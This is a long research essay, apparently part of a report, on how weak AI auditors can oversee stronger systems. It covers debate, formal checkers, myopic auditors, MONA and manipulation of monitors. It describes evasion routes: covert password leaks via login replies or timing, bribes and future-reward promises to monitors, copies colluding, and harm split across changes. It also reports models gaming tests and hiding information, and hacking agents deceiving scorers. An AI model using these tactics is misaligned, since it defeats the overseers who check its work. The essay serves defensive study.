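Most of what a company wants to know about a security redesign can't be turned into a polynomial. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed replacing the algebra with an opponent. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each trying to win, and a weaker judge decides. If one says that a change is safe, the other can point to the function where it claims there is a problem, then to a line in that function, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle without reading the rest. In an idealised version with perfect players, debate can settle the same very large class of problems as interactive proofs.

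Debate rests on several assumptions that the sum-check protocol doesn't need. The judge must answer the small final question correctly. The debaters must be competing, since two that cooperate can agree to hide a problem. And the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this last assumption can fail in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater might present an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of them false, without knowing which one. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false step either. A step the judge picks at random will look fine 99.9% of the time, so the honest debater loses even though the two debaters are equally capable.

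*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, offers a reply. In its protocol, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability of each. The first debater can then contest an estimate as too high or too low. The estimator doesn't need to find the false step. It can give every step a probability of 99.9%, and an opponent who doesn't know where the error is can't reliably improve on that. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 1,000 hold would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, far too low to accept the conclusion.

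A limitation of this reply is that the outcome can depend on differences of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate. If each estimate had been 99.99% instead, the same calculation would have given 90%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee results only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A long honest argument in which every step is essential may not qualify, although Lean handles such arguments well.

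Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. But these judges lacked information more than ability, and the debaters could show them verified quotations from the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate clearly helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but on other tasks it was sometimes no better than letting the judge answer alone. Engels and colleagues later projected that a much weaker judge would do little better than guessing. The theory behind debate is promising, but debate does not yet give a weak judge anything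 like the protection of a small soundness error.

### A solver for ordinary rules

In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to apply formal checking to the everyday work of AI agents. In their system, FormalJudge, a language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions and answers the ones that need reading, while ordinary code extracts prices, dates and other structured data. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas hold, then applies the rules to those facts.

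In one of their illustrations, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800, and the hotel booking has to start on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The solver finds that the budget rule holds, because 750 is less than 800, but that the date rule fails, because 15 March comes before 16 March. A language model asked for an overall opinion might well miss the extra night.

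Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with a language model that judged the same records directly. Both methods used Claude Opus 4.5, and the ranges below cover seven agents.

| Test | What the auditor looks for | Model alone | FormalJudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 53–72% | 72–84% |
| VitaBench | Broken requirements in food, shop and travel orders | 59–74% | 64–82% |
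| Deceivers | Made-up results that hide a failure | 61–71% | 90–97% |

The most relevant result for narrow auditors comes from a separate test on the Deceivers tasks. With FormalJudge, a 7-billion-parameter language model was more than 90% accurate at spotting deception by agents ten times its size. When models judged directly, their accuracy fell from about 78–85% to 62–71% as the agents got larger.

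These percentages measure agreement with a panel of three leading models, which voted on the correct label for each record. If a fabrication fooled both the panel and an auditor, the auditor would be marked correct. Opus 4.5 was itself on the panel. It's also unclear how much the solver contributed. Once the facts are fixed, a few lines of ordinary code could check that 750 is less than 800 just as well. Much of the gain probably came from asking the language model small questions instead of one large one.

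Zhou and colleagues describe the design as immune to persuasion because the solver uses only facts from the agent's actions and their results, not the agent's explanations. This is true of the solver, but a language model still extracts some of those facts from a record that the agent partly wrote. A price taken directly from an airline's booking system is hard to fake, but an agent that can create a realistic patient file could make it look as though it had consulted the real one. The solver would then apply valid logic to a false fact.

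FormalJudge passes a record only if every rule holds, but when a harmful record breaks just one rule, an agent can often get it passed by misleading the language model about a single fact. Errors also accumulate without deception. If each of twenty facts is 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all are correct is only about 82%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining errors come from extracting facts and from breaking the request into rules. The agents in their tests were not trying to fool this particular extractor, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an agent that was. Still, an attacker has fewer ways to influence the outcome when the language model answers narrow questions than when it gives the verdict itself.

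### The specification gap

Lean guarantees that the theorem in the file follows from its axioms, but it doesn't check whether that theorem is the one people wanted. Any formal rule has the same limit. The *specification gap* is the difference between what a rule requires and what people wanted it to ensure.

The gap can be tiny. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so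 6 − 20 is 0. If a statement asks for two primes whose sum minus the target is zero, then 3 and 3 work for 20 and every larger even number. Karazoupis used such a truncated difference, and the result passed all six kernel checks. Adding kernels would not help, because none of the six made a mistake.

Some gaps between papers and their formal versions are easy to see. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in an earlier release, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees the attached code could easily assume so. Anthropic published a list of differences between its lattice papers and their formal versions, and Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cites that list as a reason for care.

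Others take work to rule out. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that an AI from the company Axiom recently proved in Lean. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The statement of the exotic-sphere theorem is easier to trust because it adapts one from Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts check.

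A formal proof can also differ from the written proof beside it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, so the mismatch matters mainly to someone relying on the written argument. The paper also shows, more generally, that no program can always translate ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully. A company may still translate a particular rule well, but it can't automate the translation and be guaranteed a faithful result.

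For the software company, the hard part is writing the specification. Under the fixed rule from earlier, no change may send the password file to an outside address. A formal checker might prove that a change obeys this rule on every possible input, which is far more than testing could show. But the large system could obey the rule and still copy the passwords into an ordinary log that another service uploads every night. If the company tightens the rule so that nothing leaving the company may depend on the passwords, the checker rejects the login page, because whether the page lets someone in depends on the password.

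The company therefore makes an exception for the login page's replies, which is enough to allow a leak. An eight-character password made from the 95 characters on a keyboard contains about 53 bits of information. The large system could give the login page two wordings for "wrong password" and have it choose between them according to the next bit of the stored password. An outside accomplice would have the whole password after 53 failed attempts. If the company allows only one wording, the page can leak the same bits by varying how long it takes to reply. In both cases, the password leaks even though the checker applies its rule correctly.

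Who writes the specification also matters. If the large system drafts it along with the code, it can leave a gap on purpose, as Karazoupis did. The Lean manual's procedure avoids this by having the principal write the specification, but that only helps if people can understand what they have written. This is harder for a complete account of what a login page may reveal than for a short statement about sorting a list.

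Some people in online forums are much more optimistic. They argue that tools without general intelligence can audit almost anything, including a system smarter than its makers. Suppose that finding a plan that does what people asked takes 2⁴⁰ operations, and that finding one that also serves a hidden aim takes 2⁶⁰, because such plans are a million times rarer. Auditors could then measure the system's computation and demand an explanation for any excess. They add that cryptographic methods can stop the system from faking its records.

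The part about records is sound, at least in principle. Interactive proofs like sum-check can show that a system ran a particular computation, and the auditor needs no general intelligence to check them. The part about rare plans wrongly assumes that the system searches blindly. A system can find a good plan with 2⁴⁰ operations and then add a hidden fault with hardly any more, as with the login function and its secret username. Even a perfect record of the computation wouldn't show whether the result was acceptable. To check that, the auditor needs a rule written by someone who knows what to put in it.

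## Myopia: auditors that care only about the present case

Rules cover only what their authors thought of, so many of the software company's 10,000 daily changes will still need an auditor that uses judgement. An auditor that has learned to judge may also have acquired goals, and the large system can then try to offer it favours in return for a verdict. One proposed protection is to make the auditor myopic, so that it cares only about its score on the present case and favours that arrive later shouldn't influence it.

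In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from rewards for what it does. Designers control how much the future counts with a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. At step *i*, training pushes the system to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward at that step. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. If γ is 0, only rᵢ remains. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, call an agent that weighs rewards this way "time-limited myopic", and describe it as having a discount rate of zero. (Economists use the term the other way round. For them, a rate of zero means that the future counts as much as the present.)

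Xu and Hubinger also distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition. Training is myopic if rewards from later cases don't affect how it adjusts the auditor's behaviour in the present one. Cognition is myopic if the trained auditor is trying to do well only in the present case. A developer can make training myopic by setting the discount factor γ to zero, but this doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. For example, some people care about the effects of their actions a million years from now, even though evolution never selected anyone for those effects.

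### The argument about bribes

The case for a myopic auditor has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To bribe an auditor, the audited system has to offer something that the auditor wants.
2. The payment arrives after the verdict, when the present case is over.
3. A myopic auditor gives no weight to anything that happens after the present case.
4. So no bribe can change its verdict.

The same reasoning applies to threats, since an auditor that doesn't care about tomorrow won't mind if the company replaces it then. Drexler's proposal to limit collusion by having AI systems make single-move decisions relies on a similar idea.

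*Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, applies this reasoning to an AI that monitors another copy of itself. If the monitor wants only the reward from its own *episode* (a set of actions that share a reward), it gains nothing by covering for the other copy. It also risks a low score, because the developer might use that episode for training. The company therefore has to be careful about how it scores its auditor. If it scores each verdict separately, the present case is one change. If it scores the auditor on its accuracy over a month, the present case is the whole month, which gives the large system time to return a favour.

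A myopic auditor can still be bribed if the large system can reward it immediately. If the system can reach the computer that stores the auditor's scores, it can raise the score for the present case, and the auditor has every reason to accept. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) warns that it often takes so little to satisfy reward-seeking AIs that other AIs, or people trying to take power, can easily win them over. The company therefore has to keep the scores out of the large system's reach.

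### The button game

The premise that an auditor cares only about the present case can fail in less obvious ways. Xu and Hubinger show this with a game in which pressing a button earns an agent 1 point now but loses it 10 points in the next episode. They want agents to press it reliably, because an agent that holds back is giving up reward now to get more later, as a deceptive AI would.

In an audit, pressing the button corresponds to reporting a harmful change. Suppose a report earns the auditor 1 point, but the large system retaliates by making the next case so confusing that the auditor loses 10 points on it. An auditor that adds up its points over both cases would stay silent, because reporting leaves it 9 points worse off. A myopic auditor would report, because it counts only the 1 point from the present case.

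But the myopic auditor may itself be suffering from an earlier report. Its score in the present case depends on what the previous auditor did:

| | This auditor reports | This auditor stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous auditor reported | −9 | −10 |
| Previous auditor stayed silent | 1 | 0 |

In both rows, reporting is better by one point, and nothing the auditor does now can change which row it is in. But suppose it knows that the previous auditor was an identical copy. Whatever reasoning leads it to report presumably led the copy to report too. Realistically, either both report and it scores −9, or both stay silent and it scores 0. Silence now looks better by 9 points even counting only the present case, so the auditor protects the next case without caring about it. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *superrationality*.

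The copies don't need to be identical. If the auditor thinks the previous one made the same choice as it does with probability *q*, it expects 1 − 10*q* points from reporting and −10(1 − *q*) from silence. Silence has the higher expected score once *q* is above 0.55, which is only slightly better than chance.

Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose instead that a report costs 10 points to every auditor working after the thousandth case, including the one who files it, if it is among them. An auditor that knows it is on case 5 will report, because others bear the cost. An auditor that puts probability *p* on being past the thousandth case expects

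1 − 10p

points from a report, so it stays silent if *p* is above 10%. It is as selfish and short-sighted as its designers wanted, but it doesn't know which auditor it is. A real auditor might be unsure whether it is in training or in use. The company could label every case, but the auditor would have to believe the labels, and a company that tests its auditor with planted faults has a reason to make tests look real.

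Xu and Hubinger suggest that most of these problems come from agents being "too smart", and that a "dumb decision theory" might help. An agent using one would always act against its own copies when doing so benefited it, and would never consider which step it was on. A commenter on their post replied that building such an agent would probably be about as hard as aligning it. That may be true of a highly capable AI, but it seems much less of an obstacle for a narrow auditor. A small program that sorts code changes has no representation of its copies, so it cannot reason about them in this way, and a myopic auditor may therefore be safer if it is also narrow.

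### What training produces

Myopia also doesn't ensure that the auditor has the right goal. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button. Similarly, an auditor might learn to give whatever verdict keeps the company's work moving, and care about this only in the present case. It would be useless even though no bribe could sway it. A myopic goal can be written to fit any sequence of actions, so knowing that an auditor is myopic never guarantees that it is safe.

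According to Redwood Research, some current models already show signs of seeking reward. But a model that seeks reward may also care about reward in other episodes. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (March 2026) estimates a 55% chance that near-future reward-seeking AIs will care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they will also care about other episodes and hide this so that training doesn't change it, and a 20% chance that they will care about other episodes without such hiding. These estimates are tentative, but they imply a 45% chance that a reward-seeking auditor wouldn't be myopic.

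One reason for doubt is that the texts AI models learn from usually treat all copies of a model as a single individual. The same post describes a model that researchers had built to cheat for reward. When they asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector, it reasoned about how to weaken them subtly, although nobody was going to use the detector in that episode. The post also suggests that rewarding a model in one episode for honestly reporting what it did in another would counter this tendency, because the model would lose reward by covering up. The company could therefore train its auditor on cases that require it to report its own copies, but this might also teach an auditor with wider aims to hide those aims until training ends.

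### Selection across training runs

The process that selects among fully myopic learners may not itself be myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave simple agents a game much like the one about reporting. At each step, an agent chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always raised its reward at that step by half a point and lowered its reward at the next step by a whole point. With γ at zero, the agents should have defected every time, and with ordinary training they almost always learned to.

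Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, although γ was still zero. A learner that habitually cooperated had usually done so one step earlier, so it tended to score higher when the learners were compared.

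Selection wasn't the only cause. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward each action brings, agents with γ at zero cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent collects rewards near 0 while it mostly cooperates and near −½ while it mostly defects. Cooperating can therefore look as good as defecting, even though defecting brings a higher reward at every choice.

Suppose the software company trains fifty auditors and keeps those with the best average scores each month. An auditor that happens to be lenient, and so gets easier cases from the large system, may score higher than the others without planning anything. A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post argued that common training methods should discourage this sort of cooperation because they adjust individual actions, but that selection among whole agents could bring it back. The Q-learning result suggests that adjusting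 individual actions isn't always enough.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its restraint. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though as much as 20% remained with ten learners and selection at every step. The method didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. It also assumes that the copies don't affect one another. Fifty auditors checking the same large system would violate that assumption, because the system can remember which of them was lenient.

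### Payment from far away

In a February 2026 post titled *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised another difficulty. A score is an entry in a record, and whoever controls the record years from now can change it. The large system could promise that once it runs the company's computers, it will go back and give today's verdict the highest possible score. An auditor that cares about its final score for the present case, even if that score is set years later, has a reason to consider the offer.

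Redwood Research mentions this kind of promise as one way for an AI to win over its monitor. The AI might not even have to make the promise, because a monitor could work out for itself that a future AI might reward those who had helped it, or could suspect that it was already inside a simulation run by such an AI. Redwood Research calls both possibilities speculative. They show that an auditor that cares only about the present case can still care about what happens much later, which setting γ to zero doesn't address. An auditor that cared only about its score as it stood at the end of the day would ignore the promise.

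Limiting the auditor's possible reward also makes the large system's promises less effective. Suppose a correct report is almost sure to earn 1 point, and the auditor gives the promise a one-in-a-million chance of coming true. Without a limit, the large system could outweigh the report by promising more than a million points, which it can easily do. If the auditor cares only about a score that can never go above 1, the same promise is worth at most a millionth of a point. But this protection depends on the auditor expecting a reward for reporting. Redwood Research points out that an AI's attacks may eventually become so subtle that developers couldn't recognise them even after careful inspection. Reporting such an attack would earn nothing, so a promise worth a millionth of a point could decide the verdict.

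*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), also by Mallen, compares an AI that wants reward to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer only while obeying looks like the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog and there is spilled food nearby, a full dog is more useful than a hungry one. A company might therefore give its auditor plenty of reward whatever the verdict, so that outside offers lose their appeal. But the prospect of reward would then give the auditor no reason to report anything, and the company would have to rely on whatever other habits training had left in it.

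### MONA

The most developed method of myopic training is for the system that acts, rather than for its auditor. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, introduced Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Their problem was that an agent which learns only from immediate rewards can't learn long tasks, because early steps rarely pay off at once. So an overseer looks at each step and predicts how useful it will be later. The agent learns to maximise

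rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Rewards from later steps never influence how the agent learns to take this one. It can still learn long plans, provided that each step makes sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code for those tests to grade, in effect building its own auditor. It was rewarded for writing correct tests and then for writing code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. For example, it might test only that an empty list gives 0, then write a program that always returns 0. It did well on its own tests and badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the rewards at each step were the same, but the model did worse on its own tests and better on the researchers' because the reward for passing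 no longer encouraged it to write easy tests.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's designers, Filan (2025) raised a doubt about this result. If trivial tests are correct, they should earn as much as thorough ones, so a myopic agent should have no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the language model grading the tests probably gave thorough ones somewhat higher scores, as a human would, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. So part of MONA's success probably came from how the grader scored thoroughness. Ordinary training used the same grader, but there the incentive to write easy tests outweighed the higher scores for thorough ones.

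A second experiment had the model assess loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and its decisions were better than they could have been without knowing nationality. With MONA, its decisions were about as good as they could be without that knowledge. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. The monitor may not have mattered much, because the results were similar when the team accidentally reversed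 its reward.

The third experiment was a simple grid game that ended when a camera saw a box fall into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored with both, but the myopic agent scored once and stopped.

MONA's benefits disappear if the approval depends on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan experiment, the team based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to influence the copy's decisions through its tone. Richard Ngo raised a related objection in 2020, that an overseer who imagines the future can imagine it wrongly. Suppose an AI is writing a novel full of propaganda for AI. An overseer who reads the opening may correctly predict that the book will sell, fail to see why, and approve. Filan told Lindner that an overseer will reward such a plan only if they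 foresee its success but not how it comes about. Lindner agreed, but thought this combination was uncommon and that training was unlikely to find such plans.

An auditor should be easier to train this way than the system it checks. Its job ends with the verdict, and if the company planted the fault, it can score the verdict immediately, without anyone having to predict later effects. An auditor's designers most need to copy MONA's rule against letting outcomes into the score. Suppose the company scored each verdict by whether a security incident followed within a month. An auditor that could discourage staff from reporting incidents would then get better scores by doing so. Setting γ to zero wouldn't remove that incentive, because the score for the present case would itself depend on what happened over the next month.

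The company could also use MONA on the large system, so that training no longer rewarded it for weakening a test today to get worse code through tomorrow. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to reduce performance somewhat, because the system wouldn't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognize as good, and they don't recommend MONA for today's systems. MONA also isn't guaranteed to work, because a step that looks good now may happen to be the start of a harmful plan, and the agent can then find the rest by accident.

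### Persuasion within one case

Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and its overseer's present approval, but no incentive to influence later ones. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. Making the auditor myopic doesn't help either, because an auditor with no interest in the future can still believe a promise to fix a flaw in a later change.

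Myopia may even make an auditor easier to wear down. Governments often refuse to pay ransoms because paying one invites more kidnappings. An auditor that cared about future cases would have a similar reason to resist pressure, but a myopic auditor would not.

### Harm spread over many cases

Suppose the company blocks any change whose estimated harm is above 1, and the large system submits ten changes with a harm of 0.3 each. An auditor that judges each change separately passes all ten, for a total harm of 3. An auditor that keeps a running total would pass three and block the fourth, which would take the total from 0.9 to 1.2.

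An auditor can use a running total of estimated harm without caring about the future, because remembering past cases doesn't require planning for later ones. A simple program could keep the total and show it to the auditor with each new change. But one total for the whole company wouldn't work. If the auditor overestimated the harm of harmless changes by 0.001 on average, 10,000 changes a day would add 10 points, and the total would reach the limit after about a thousand changes. The program would have to keep separate totals, perhaps one for each secret that the changes could expose, but the large system could look for harm that none of them covers.

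Adding up scores also fails when each change is harmless by itself. One change might make a debugging log on a locked server record login requests in full, including passwords. A week later, another might let an outside support firm read the debugging logs. Each change could reasonably score near zero, but together they leak every password. To catch this, the auditor has to consider what all the company's software does after each change, which takes far more general understanding than reading one change.

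Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping an agent's steps small enough that no single step can do unacceptable damage. Small steps are easier to check, but they also let the large system split a harmful plan into more pieces. The company could show its auditor months of changes but score only the latest verdict, which would keep the auditor's incentives short-sighted without limiting what it sees. But those months of changes would also include every comment and explanation the large system had written, giving the system many more chances to persuade the auditor.

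## Manipulation: what argument and selected evidence do to AI auditors

After the small auditor blocks a change, the large system can try to reverse the verdict without editing the code. It might argue that the suspicious line is harmless, which changes how the auditor interprets the evidence. Or it might share only the tests that the change passed, which changes what evidence the auditor sees. An auditor that refuses to read explanations is safe from persuasion but can still draw the wrong conclusion from a one-sided set of tests, so the company needs a defence against each.

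### What a single reply can do

Rohit Krishnan's experiment in *Who Audits the Auditors?* isolates the effect of an explanation. One model, the actor, made a decision and put together a file to justify it. Another model audited the file and gave a verdict. In most versions the actor then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict. The 150 cases concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and what a developer should disclose about an AI model's weaknesses before launch. In each case the actor had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the written policy.

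When the actor couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When it could, 12% of verdicts changed from suspicious or noncompliant to compliant, sometimes with caveats, although the reply contained no new evidence. If the true rate without a reply had also been 12%, the chance of no wrong approvals in 25 cases would have been 0.88²⁵, or about 4%, so the replies probably caused the change. The size of the effect is uncertain because at most 125 cases included a reply, which means only about 15 verdicts changed at most.

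In one disclosure case, a model had cleared its overall launch threshold but had done badly on support for small businesses. The policy treated such a weakness as important unless the developer had disclosed it or had an approved way of dealing with it. The auditor noticed that the file didn't show whether either condition was met. The actor conceded that the record was incomplete, but argued that it would be reasonable to certify the model with an explicit disclosure and leave the weakness to follow-up testing. Krishnan calls the result "caveat laundering": the auditor treats the missing condition as a caveat to approval instead of a reason to refuse, which makes the approval sound careful.

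Krishnan also tried reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency, polish or a cooperative tone in place of evidence. The reminder cut the share of verdicts changed by persuasion from 12% to 4%, and the overall rate of wrong approvals from about 11% to about 5%. The remaining failures were all in disclosure cases, especially those where the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and aim its reply at whatever point the auditor had not settled. A company could therefore send back only a verdict and a category, such as "possible password leak", though that would make it harder for an honest author to fix the fault.

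The experiment can't show whether the reminder also made auditors reject valid corrections, because every case lacked sufficient evidence. An auditor that ignored all replies would have had no persuasion failures, but a real auditor has to accept some corrections. The actor also had only one reply. If each further reply had an independent 12% chance of working, at least one of ten would work 72% of the time. Even at 4%, at least one would work about a third of the time. Repeated arguments might instead make an auditor harder to persuade, but a company loses little by allowing one reply per change and counting resubmissions as replies.

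### A rule about new evidence

Krishnan considers a stricter defence for cases where the auditor objects that the file doesn't support some required condition. The verdict may then become favourable only if the actor supplies admissible evidence for that condition, or if the auditor explicitly withdraws the condition and explains why. He sees two problems with this rule. Someone would have to foresee what might count as evidence, which removes much of the benefit of using a language model as an auditor. And people often change their minds for good reasons when somebody analyses the same facts differently.

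Four possible replies from the large system show where the rule works. In each case, the auditor has blocked a change because it appears to send passwords outside the company.

| Reply | Effect of the rule | Is that the right result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We will fix this next week" | The change stays blocked | Yes |
| A log from the company's own test machine, showing that no password left | The change can pass | Yes, if the test covered the suspicious line |
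| "That address is our backup server, as the file you already have shows" | The change stays blocked | No, if the auditor misread the file |
| "Passwords for test accounts don't count" | The change passes if the auditor withdraws the condition | It depends on what the company meant |

The backup server is the kind of case behind Krishnan's objection. The auditor has made a mistake, but the reply contains no new evidence, and the auditor has no reason to withdraw the condition, since passwords still shouldn't leave the company. One fix would be to treat the reply as a suggestion about where to look. A fresh copy of the auditor that hasn't read the argument could receive the file and the question "Does this address belong to the company?" The verdict would change only if the copy answered yes. The large system could then add to what the auditor examines, but it couldn't supply the conclusion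 or remove anything from the file.

This repair works only when a reply leads to something an auditor can check. Whether a weakness matters enough to delay a launch is a judgement, and a fresh copy would have little to go on besides the policy and its own opinion. The dispute about test accounts raises a similar problem, because a system that can talk an auditor into approval can probably talk it into withdrawing a condition. But a withdrawal leaves a written statement of which requirement the auditor dropped. The company can have a person read every such statement, which is much less work than reading every reply.

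A narrow auditor seems better suited to the rule than the general models in the experiment. If it does only one kind of check, its designers can list the admissible evidence in advance, such as a test result or an entry in the company's register of addresses. They couldn't write such a list for an auditor that assesses whether a risk is "adequately mitigated". A real drawback of the list is that some harmless changes would stay blocked because their evidence wasn't on it.

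### AI analysts that took the agents' side

In Krishnan's experiment, the actor addressed its argument to the auditor. The METR investigation of the Hugging Face hack suggests that an auditor may absorb another system's point of view just by reading a record of its work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who carried out the investigation, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a total of six days at OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, to go through the 1,300 transcripts. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, puts the length of the transcripts at roughly 10,000 novels, which would take one person about forty years of full-time work to read at eight hours a novel.

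GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading, often managing large teams of sub-agents, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, but short extracts were hard to interpret without context, so they had to rely largely on the agents' conclusions.

Some of the failures were ordinary errors. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another episode shows how an analyst could adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. A hacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, with a description that made it sound harmless. The analyst never clearly stated in its write-up that this was malicious and deceptive.

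In a follow-up review, another analyst suggested that the previous analyst might have overstated the problem, partly because the hacking agent had "approval from the board". The board was the unauthorised message board where the hacking agents were coordinating the attack, so the analyst had treated the other attackers' consent as a manager's permission.

In their recorded reasoning, the hacking agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, and they don't seem to have written any of this for the analysts. But the transcripts contained their private reasoning and their messages to each other along with their actions, so the analysts received the agents' view of events with the record. In the notation used earlier, the evidence *e* and the message *m* arrived in the same file. Denying the audited system a reply doesn't help then, and here a second opinion from another AI made the account worse.

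A narrow program could have checked the approval better, by comparing the approver's name with a list of people entitled to approve the change and finding no match. But somebody would first have had to notice the episode in all those transcripts and realise that approval was in question, and the general models were useful for that.

Wijk and colleagues saw neither analyst straightforwardly lie, and have no specific evidence that either one played down the deception on purpose. But they can't rule out deliberate deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Changing the prompts gave somewhat better results. They believe, though they didn't test it, that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. Albergotti reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation".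 Wijk and colleagues add that it would have been infeasible in the time available without AI.

### A third model that warns the target

Another defence is to leave the conversation open and have a different model watch it. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people, who had an AI's help in choosing between job candidates, investment funds or business strategies, or in deciding which files a coding agent could read. In half of each person's tasks, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to pick the weaker candidate. Some participants had a "warden", a model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden couldn't block messages or see the AI's private reasoning.

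With a warden, people made the manipulative AI's target choice 30.4% of the time, down from 65.4% without one. The 65.4% includes anyone who would have made that choice anyway. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it was monitoring. It helped least in the hiring task, where the fall of 19 percentage points wasn't statistically significant.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, the warden too often flagged normal discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision. But some of the caution did little harm, because people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the files it needed.

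Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model played the person making the decision. These are closer to the situation of an AI auditor. Within each model family, the strongest model tried to manipulate the weakest, under four conditions:

| Warden | How often the manipulator succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 34.7% |
| As capable as the target | 13.5% |
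| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the manipulator | 10.8% |

Almost all the benefit came from having any warden, and making it as capable as the manipulator added less than three points. This is some of the better evidence for weak auditors, although the wardens were small general models rather than narrow ones. A likely explanation is that a warden has an easier job than the target, because it needs to notice that someone is pushing for a particular choice but doesn't have to work out which choice is best.

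However, the manipulators were told to win over the target, and a system that knew about the warden could write its messages to influence both. Participants' trust in the warden averaged 3.9 out of 5, so a warden that had been fooled might do a lot of damage. Wachowiak and colleagues also tried simply telling the target to be sceptical, much like Krishnan's reminder. This performed competitively, but several of the wardens did better.

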